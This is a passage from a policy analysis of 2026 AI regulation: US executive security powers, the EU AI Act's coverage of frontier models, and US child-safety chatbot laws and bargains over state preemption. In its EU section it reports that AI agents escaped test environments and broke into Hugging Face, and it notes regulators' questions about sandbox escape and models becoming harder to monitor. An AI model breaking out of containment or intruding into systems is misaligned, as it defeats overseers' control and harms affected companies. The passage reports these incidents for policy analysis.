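The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

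*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the force's powers. A president cannot create new legal authority over private companies with a social media post, and no statute supports the force's later demand that all developers report safety incidents. But its members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson can send subpoenas, and Michael can influence which companies get defense contracts. Either might use those powers against a developer that ignored the force.

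The task force's main job is to keep the United States in the lead. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The task force may still recommend strict security for model weights, since a stolen model would help a rival. It has less reason to recommend a pause in training, which would slow the United States whether or not a rival also paused.

### What speed and secrecy cost

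The security frame's clearest advantage is speed. Lutnick's letter had its effect within hours, whereas the FTC sent its subpoenas twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If a model really could cause a disaster, an official with this kind of power might be able to act in time.

Secrecy also has uses. A company will describe the weak points in its security more fully if the answers stay confidential, and a public report on how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would itself be dangerous. Some tests also require secret knowledge. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to learn which of Claude's answers on nuclear subjects are dangerous. Few people outside the government could judge that. Intelligence agencies may also have information that a consumer agency would lack about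 which foreign groups are trying to steal a model.

But secrecy also makes it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one. The public first read the Fable letter because Bloomberg obtained it. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a company has fewer arguments for challenging an order. An executive order of June 2 directed officials to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" through a classified testing process. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) concludes that this process was almost certainly unfinished when Lutnick acted ten days later. Once it is finished, outsiders will be unable to check whether officials apply the threshold equally to companies they like and dislike. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had reason to ask whether it was being treated equally, although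 nothing in the record of the Fable case shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility.

Courts provide some check. Lin read the administrative record and found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. But her ruling came six months after the designation, and the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court reasoned that suspending it would mean "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Judges often defer like this when the government cites national security, and most developers would have more trouble than Anthropic paying for two lawsuits while they wait.

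Executive powers are also easy to reverse. Trump ended the reporting duty in a day, and BIS abandoned the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with most of it. The Fable controls lasted 18 days. Quick reversal can be useful, since a mistaken suspension did less harm than it would have if Congress had needed to repeal it. But it weakens duties that must last for years, such as protecting weights or reporting on training, because a developer has little reason to set up a department for a duty it expects the next president to cancel.

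Congress could combine the two by passing a law that requires reports on training and keeps them confidential. The defense authorization bill would be a natural place for this requirement, because it passes every year and the armed services committees already handle classified matters. The four bills competing for inclusion in this year's version deal with exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

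## Product safety: how the EU AI Act came to cover frontier models

American officials could drop the chip diffusion rule and the training reports so quickly because Congress had voted for neither. The European Union (EU), by contrast, has put duties on frontier developers into a statute, the AI Act of 2024, which it wrote mainly as a product safety law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, but the final text had a whole chapter on them. The Act's history is a good test of whether the first description of a problem permanently determines which tools are used to address it.

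### Why the Commission treated AI as a product

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power. The recitals of the draft AI Act, which EU Monitor reproduces, base it on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU replace differing national rules that hinder trade in its internal market. Only the limits on police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, rely on a separate power over personal data.

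Article 114 also had a political advantage. A law based on it needs a qualified majority of national governments, so no single government can veto it, whereas a broad EU law against discrimination would need all 27 governments to agree.

The market frame also brought in the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee, which the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* lists as provisionally responsible for the proposal. The civil liberties committee wanted to share responsibility, and in December 2021 Parliament put the two jointly in charge.

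The EU has regulated toys, machinery and many other goods in much the same way since the 1980s. The manufacturer states the product's intended purpose and checks the product against legal requirements, usually with the help of technical standards. This check is called a conformity assessment, and for some riskier products an independent body must carry it out. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product in every member state. National market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and can order a recall.

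The draft applied these steps to AI and sorted systems into risk classes, mostly by intended purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and medical devices, needed a conformity assessment. Chatbot makers only had to tell users they were dealing with a machine, a duty that became part of Article 50. The Act imposes no duties for spam filters and most other systems, as EUbusiness notes.

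### A hiring tool and a language model

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act classifies the software as high-risk because its intended purpose is recruitment. The company must document its training data, look for bias in the rankings and let a person override them. It can do this because it knows what the software is for and what a bad result looks like.

Suppose a small firm builds the same tool on a general-purpose language model. The developer sells the model for general assistance and so has no high-risk purpose to declare. Under the 2021 draft, the small firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document training data it had never seen, which the developer had but had no duty to share.

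The scheme fits catastrophic risk even less well. No developer would list the design of a pathogen as an intended purpose. Product law makes manufacturers consider foreseeable misuse, but the draft applied that requirement only to systems already classed as high-risk. A model may also have abilities that its developer never planned, and an assessment for one purpose may not cover them.

### From exclusion to a separate chapter

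General-purpose AI entered the draft Act in November 2021, when Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body of national governments), proposed exempting such systems unless someone gave them a regulated purpose. In May 2022 France, the next chair, instead proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others could put to high-risk uses.

Developers objected, and in September 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that *TIME* published in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had been arguing the opposite since 2021. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the duties but left the Commission to define them in a later act.

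Parliament had not yet voted when ChatGPT came out, so its members could respond to it. Their June 2023 position put duties directly on developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to test for and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a model, whatever its purpose.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. They argued that a law about risky uses should not regulate the technology itself, and that strict rules would hold back European developers. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models. Supporters of binding rules replied that only the developer can test a model thoroughly or repair it, so exempting developers would move the burden to the smaller European firms that buy from them.

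The negotiators reached a compromise on December 8, 2023. It kept binding duties but applied the heavier ones only to the most capable models. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

### The 10²⁵ threshold and the new duties

Article 53 applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties partly solve the problem of the small firm with the hiring tool. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from those two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

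Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of that computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the line. The American bills and orders mostly use 10²⁶, ten times as much.

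The computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, since better methods produce more capable models with less computation. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing such a risk.

The Commission set up the AI Office within its own staff in early 2024 to supervise these providers. National authorities do most of the enforcement for other AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid model. The duties apply at all five points in a developer's work, but each has limits.

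| Point | Duty for a model with systemic risk | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it | Needs no approval; doubtful for a model never meant for sale |
| Internal use | Assess and reduce risks from development as well as use | An exemption for research and testing |
| Security of model weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The Act does not define "adequate" |
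| Testing before release | Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior | The developer normally runs the tests |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | The definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses |

### The first requests for information

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By then it had heard about the summer's hacks by AI agents. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public.

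The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. August 24 is probably right, because Mätzler represents model providers and August 29 was a Saturday.

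More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and missing summaries of training data. Developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. American officials had no statute that let them routinely ask such questions.

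If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for breaching the model duties is the same.

The office may struggle to use these powers on several developers at once, because its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers. This channel could matter most for internal models, which outside experts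 rarely see.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of late November it was still gathering information and had announced no fine.

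Several nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers want it to go further. In an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Self-declaration is normal in product law, but there an inspector can buy a toy in a shop and test it, which is not possible with a model that a company uses only internally.

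### Whether the Act covers an escaped test model

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether this exemption covers the break-ins, which all happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover such activity. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

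A Commission official conceded part of this, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. If the official is right, the Commission's November question about where the incidents affected the EU also helps to establish its jurisdiction.

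The comparison is a better argument that someone should have authority over such an escape than that the Act provides it. A model that breaks into a European customer's account has affected the market, but OpenAI has not placed it on the market. The Commission would have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, if OpenAI was already supplying that model in Europe. The internal research model that carried out most of the attack is harder to bring under the Act. OpenAI could also object to a fine for conduct in July, before the Commission could impose fines.

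Some of the Act's wording supports a wider reading. Its scope includes AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use, and foreign systems whose output people use there. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments that the Act covers internally deployed models, and pays particular attention to the research exemption as an objection. Using a model every day to write a company's software looks less like research than testing it in a sandbox does, so the wider reading is more convincing for routine internal use than for the Hugging Face test.

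### What the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties, the core of the 2021 draft, were also due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also moves AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the law on machinery.

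The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. They don't require a CE mark or national inspectors, and developers could use the code of practice in place of finished standards. The part of the Act that relied on new oversight arrangements therefore started on time, while the part closest to ordinary product law was delayed. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

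Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. Companies should not count on another delay, though legislators have postponed duties once and could do so again.

### Product law and fundamental rights

Many scholars also thought product law was the wrong model for protecting fundamental rights. Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and colleagues argued in 2021 that the draft Act protected these rights too little and gave affected people no way to complain. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have since criticized the Act for combining rights protection with a product safety scheme built for other purposes.

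An engineer can measure how much weight a lift cable holds, but no similar test shows how much error in a hiring tool is compatible with equal treatment. Judges usually decide such questions by weighing the facts of a case. Under the Act, private standards bodies supply much of the detail, and most companies with high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own compliance. An employer or police force can also violate rights by the way it uses a system that passed its assessment.

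The final Act addresses some of this. People can complain to market surveillance authorities, and some organizations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. But the assessment duty was also delayed. Uuk reports that it starts in December 2027 and that the Commission is still consulting on a template for the assessment.

The best argument for treating AI as a product is that it gave the EU a legal basis it could use. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and waiting for unanimity might have produced no law at all. Product law also came with inspectors, recalls and experience of enforcing one rule in many countries. The argument from enforcement is weaker than the one from legal power, because missing standards and unprepared authorities caused the delay.

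### What made the extension possible

Slovenia raised the issue of general-purpose AI a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and France proposed duties six months before, so the chatbot does not fully explain why the Act covers these systems. The two governments could do this because the bill was still under negotiation. But these early versions treated a general-purpose system mainly as a possible component of a high-risk one. Duties based on a model's own dangers came after ChatGPT, although GPT-4 and public warnings from AI researchers in the spring of 2023 probably influenced legislators too.

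The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus contained no ban on nudification. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with the AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus was still under negotiation, and legislators added a ban that took effect on December 2. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than double the maximum for breaching the frontier duties.

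The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, three days after the date of the final Omnibus. The research exemption stayed as it was, and the Commission has had to rely on interpretation. Having a law already open for amendment therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as a shocking event. Two episodes are too few to prove this, and nudification was easier to legislate against because few companies will defend it in public. Legislators might have kept the research exemption even if the break-in had come in January.

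The product frame helped with Article 53. Manufacturers already had to give information to firms that used their parts, so legislators could extend that idea to models. For the systemic-risk duties, they drew more on a law outside product safety, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which also uses a numerical threshold, 45 million users, to place the largest platforms under the Commission's supervision.

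The product-safety frame has had a more lasting effect on when the law applies. Even the new ban on nudification covers only selling, supplying or using a system, and according to its recitals, it should not stop providers from developing the underlying capability. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban also covers tools with an innocent purpose if they foreseeably produce nudified images and lack adequate safeguards. Legislators have moved beyond intended purpose, the starting point of the 2021 draft, but a provider's duties still mostly depend on bringing a system or model to market. Legislators would have to amend the Act again to be certain that it covers models used only internally.

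## Child safety: age verification and the bargain over state AI laws

American legislators have not passed a general AI law like the EU's, but they have acted faster on harm to children than on most other AI problems. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Juliana Montoya of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in 2023. Chat logs on her phone show that chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, started sexual conversations with her, which she at first asked them to stop. The company settled with her family in January 2026.

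Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Many copy measures from social media law, especially age verification.

Republicans who wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is called preemption, also used child safety to bargain. They offered to exempt state laws that protect children, or to pass new children's laws in exchange. The preemption they sought would have covered state laws on frontier models too.

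### How a company checks someone's age

The most direct method is a document check. The user photographs a passport or driver's license and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the age is right. But the company or its contractor then holds the user's name, face and ID number. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a customer service contractor. Discord had collected the photos from people appealing decisions about their age.

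Face estimation needs no document, because software estimates the user's age from a photo or short video, which the company can then delete. NIST tested six such programs in 2024. On about six million visa photos, the most accurate one was off by 3.1 years on average, and most programs made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

An average error of three years matters a great deal near the legal limit. Suppose a program's estimates scatter around the true age in a bell curve. The chance that it judges someone to be above a cutoff is

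p = 1 − Φ((c − a) / σ)

where a is the person's true age, c is the cutoff, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. In a bell curve the average error is about 0.8σ, so an average of 3.1 years means that σ is about 3.9. With a cutoff of 18, a person who has just turned 17 would pass about 40 percent of the time.

Companies therefore often set the cutoff higher. At 25, only about 2 percent of those 17-year-olds would pass, but about 78 percent of 22-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age some other way. Yoti, a British company that sells software that estimates age from faces, has reported a lower average error of 1.3 years for teenagers. With that error and otherwise the same assumptions, about 27 percent of 17-year-olds would still pass at a cutoff of 18.

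Payment records can also be used to verify age. A bank or card company can confirm that an account belongs to an adult while telling the chatbot company little else about the user. However, the check can mistakenly pass a teenager who is an authorized user on a parent's credit card, and adults without bank accounts cannot use it.

A phone or app store can also store the user's age and send each app only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so that apps don't each need to collect an ID. But if Apple or Google checks documents to set the bracket, it holds sensitive records on almost everyone with a phone. If a parent types in a birth date instead, the company collects much less, but the bracket is wrong if the parent enters a false date or the child borrows the parent's tablet.

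Some companies guess users' ages from their behavior. OpenAI started doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults mistaken for minors can verify their age with a selfie. Most users don't have to prove their age, but the software has to analyze how everyone uses the chatbot.

Determined teenagers get around many of these checks. Britain began requiring them for pornography in July 2025. Proton VPN, whose service can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that its hourly sign-ups then rose by more than 1,400 percent. Some people fooled face scans with a video game character.

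### What the Supreme Court allowed

Adults have a right to see much of what legislators want to keep from children, so age checks raise a First Amendment problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a pornography trade group challenged a Texas law that required age verification on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. The group argued for strict scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court had used to block a similar federal law in 2004.

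The court ruled for Texas, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. The majority considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have made Texas show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

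*Paxton* gives fairly strong legal support to age checks for sexual chatbots. It gives much less support to checks for chatbots that mainly help with homework or tell stories, because children also have a right to most speech. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked the state's app store law, which would have required age verification for every app. He compared the law to making a bookstore check every customer's age at the door.

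Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbots was speech. If other judges agree, legislators will have far more freedom to regulate chatbots than websites.

### Five measures compared

| Measure | Who is bound | Main duties | Who enforces | Status |
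|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Companies that offer chatbots to the public | Keep minors off AI companions by verifying age; disclose that the chatbot is not human | US attorney general; state attorneys general, for court orders only | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 |
| App Store Accountability Act (federal bill) | App stores and app developers | Verify age category; get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | FTC and state attorneys general | Pending; Utah passed a state version in 2025 |
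| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; limit sexual content for known minors; disclose that the chatbot is AI | People harmed by a violation, through lawsuits | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California AB 1043 | Makers of operating systems, app stores and app developers | Ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device; send an age bracket to apps | State attorney general; up to $7,500 per child for intentional violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
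| UK extension of the Online Safety Act | Chatbot providers outside the existing act | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Ofcom, the communications regulator; fines up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue | Government announced it in February 2026 and sought powers in a crime bill |

The GUARD Act is Senator Hawley's bill on chatbots and children. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The first version required age checks for every chatbot. The version the committee reported to Congress in May requires them only for AI companions, though it raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved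 they were an adult. A user could prove this with a government ID, a bank record or a verified phone account, but not just by entering a birth date.

The bill's definition of an AI companion covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or "emotional interaction" and responds to a user's emotional disclosures. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce may be having such an interaction. OpenAI could check the age of every ChatGPT user, or it could train the model to sound less affectionate and argue that the definition no longer applies.

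The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that these definitions are vague and that the checks still invade privacy. In its example, a parent on military deployment sets up an AI storyteller for a young child, and under the bill the family could need an age check tied to sensitive personal or financial information. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools.

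In Britain, the gap was in the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that talks to one person and does not search the web could therefore fall outside it. The government promised to close this gap after people used Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people. Since Ofcom already enforced the act, ministers only had to extend the act's duties to more companies.

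They did not announce a frontier bill at the same time, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Such a bill would have required new definitions and probably new powers for the AI Security Institute, which still depends on companies granting it access voluntarily. The chatbot measure was easier to write, and it responded to a scandal that voters had already heard about.

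### Rules on access and rules on design

AB 1043 and the App Store Accountability Act only control access or help others control it. Apple could comply fully with either without anyone changing how a chatbot responds to a child. An age signal also does not protect vulnerable adults. In one suit that NPR describes, a 36-year-old man's family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged him to commit mass violence before he died by suicide.

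SB 243 imposes some design duties on chatbot operators. They must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring at-risk users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging the child to engage in sexual conduct. Operators can meet some of these duties with filters around the model, but may need to retrain the model to meet others. SB 243 does not require age verification, so an operator that does not know a user is 14 may avoid the duties that protect minors.

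The GUARD Act would require age checks and also forbid a company to offer a chatbot when it knows, or recklessly ignores, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence. Each offense could cost $250,000. To be confident of complying, a company would have to test its chatbot, preferably with long conversations, because some safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The British duties on illegal content would also lead providers to test, since they have to assess the risk before they can reduce it.

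Such testing, like testing whether a model will help build a weapon, requires people who try to provoke bad answers and software that detects those answers. But none of these measures requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities unrelated to children, secure its weights or report on internal use. The GUARD Act also forbids the attorney general to write rules about "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI outside the bill's own duties, so an official could not later use the act as a basis for frontier oversight.

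Many state laws may cover even less. NPR reports that industry has helped write many of the chatbot bills modeled on SB 243. Some that became law in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots.

### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their rules on AI, including those on children, deepfakes, hiring and catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to get it through the Senate.

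Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the moratorium's main Republican critics. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened it to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and other critics objected that companies could claim such a burden from almost any law that cost them money.

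Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She argued that Congress could not block the states until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). KOSA would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate had passed it in 2024, but it died in the House because Republican leaders there opposed it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

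Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was likely to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Child-safety groups also had powerful allies. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* lists governors, consumer advocates and lawmakers of both parties among the opponents, and Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led a group of them. It is unclear exactly how many votes the child-safety groups changed, but Blackburn's change of mind was the turning point, and her main stated reason was the need to protect children.

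People concerned about frontier models gained from this. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The moratorium would have threatened both. Because it covered nearly every state AI law, a parent worried about chatbots had the same reason to oppose it as a researcher worried about biological weapons. An exemption for child safety laws could remove that reason for parents if they trusted it.

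### Exemptions for children's laws

President Trump tried to achieve some of the same result with Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order that told the FTC to write its statement on accuracy. The order created the Justice Department task force on state AI laws and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

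In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not lawful state protections for children. The instructions for the task force had no such exemption, so the order did not prevent the Justice Department from suing over a children's law. Lennett describes the exemption as a nod to key lawmakers who would not give up protections for children.

The White House published its framework for that law on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or that conflict with the national strategy for AI dominance. States would keep generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. A state law on frontier models has no comparable protection, because the administration can call it a burden on the national strategy and a subject better left to the federal government.

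Blackburn's own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, offered more in exchange for preemption. It contained KOSA, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control digital copies of their voices and faces. It also included a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI for severe risks. Lennett suggests she added the program to reassure state and other lawmakers worried about AI safety. Her draft shows that a bargain over children can also cover frontier models, though she proposed to give a federal department the job that the states had begun to do.

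### The June talks and the House package

By June the White House and Republican senators were negotiating a smaller bargain. Biometric Update reports that the package could include KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act and the NO FAKES Act, but does not mention a testing program for severe risks. White House offices met child-safety groups that week and expressed support for KOSA and the app store bill, although an official said the administration had no formal position.

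Accounts of what the states would lose differ. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a three-year block on state AI regulation. Biometric Update cites Blackburn's office, which said the package would displace only state laws on the same subjects as the federal bills. If her office is right, the exchange would have left SB 53 in place and mainly replaced state rules on children and digital copies, and the industry would have gained much less than from a three-year block.

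The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group that favors preemption and also published Ambrose's report, wanted Congress to handle child safety and preemption separately. Ash Johnson, who works there, warned that combining them could "sabotage" the debate on each. She thought the children's bills were flawed, so passing them in exchange for preemption would be a bad deal.

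The House then passed a child safety bill without the wider bargain. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act passed on June 29 by 267 to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. According to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026), the bill would block private messaging for children under 13, require age checks on pornographic websites and add safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots.

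Republicans had first approved the package in committee without Democratic votes. To win Democrats over, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed to let states keep stricter laws, an arrangement known as floor preemption. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". But the package left out KOSA's duty of care, and Blackburn, Richard Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell opposed it in the Senate.

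The package contains no general preemption of AI laws. If the Senate had passed it, child-safety groups would have won part of what they wanted without conceding anything on frontier models, and the White House would have had less to offer them. But the two chambers remained divided over the duty of care, so the groups still had a reason to negotiate.

### The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

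Obernolte and Trahan instead approached preemption by starting with catastrophic risk. Their June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the bill made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

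The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the clause. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas where the bill creates federal duties: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The office's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, though the word "new" might suggest that older state laws would survive. The summary gives no three-year limit.

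Section 9 also has a savings clause, which exempts certain kinds of state law from preemption: laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, and rules on the state's own purchases. Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish one plan for preventing catastrophes and another for protecting children who use their chatbots. Under Section 9, a state could require the child protection plan but not the catastrophe plan. If the state also required reports of all serious incidents, a court would have to decide which reports protected minors.

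On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released a new outline that replaces this clause with floor preemption. State laws more protective than the bill would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. Two child-safety bills, the GUARD Act and the KIDS Act, took broadly this approach to state laws before the main frontier bill did.

Under a federal floor, lawyers could still argue about whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. For example, the federal law might give developers three days to report an incident, while a state gives them one day but requires reports only when someone has died. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

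### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single federal standard argue first that it would save money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Over 90% of the estimated saving therefore depends on the CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

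Conflicting duties are a stronger argument for preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December discussion in which Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, pointed to age verification, where some laws require companies to verify ages but also restrict the personal data they may collect or keep to do so. He added that differences between state laws hurt small companies most and might lead them to leave some states. If every state also defined a companion chatbot differently, a company with ten employees would need a lawyer before it could offer one nationwide.

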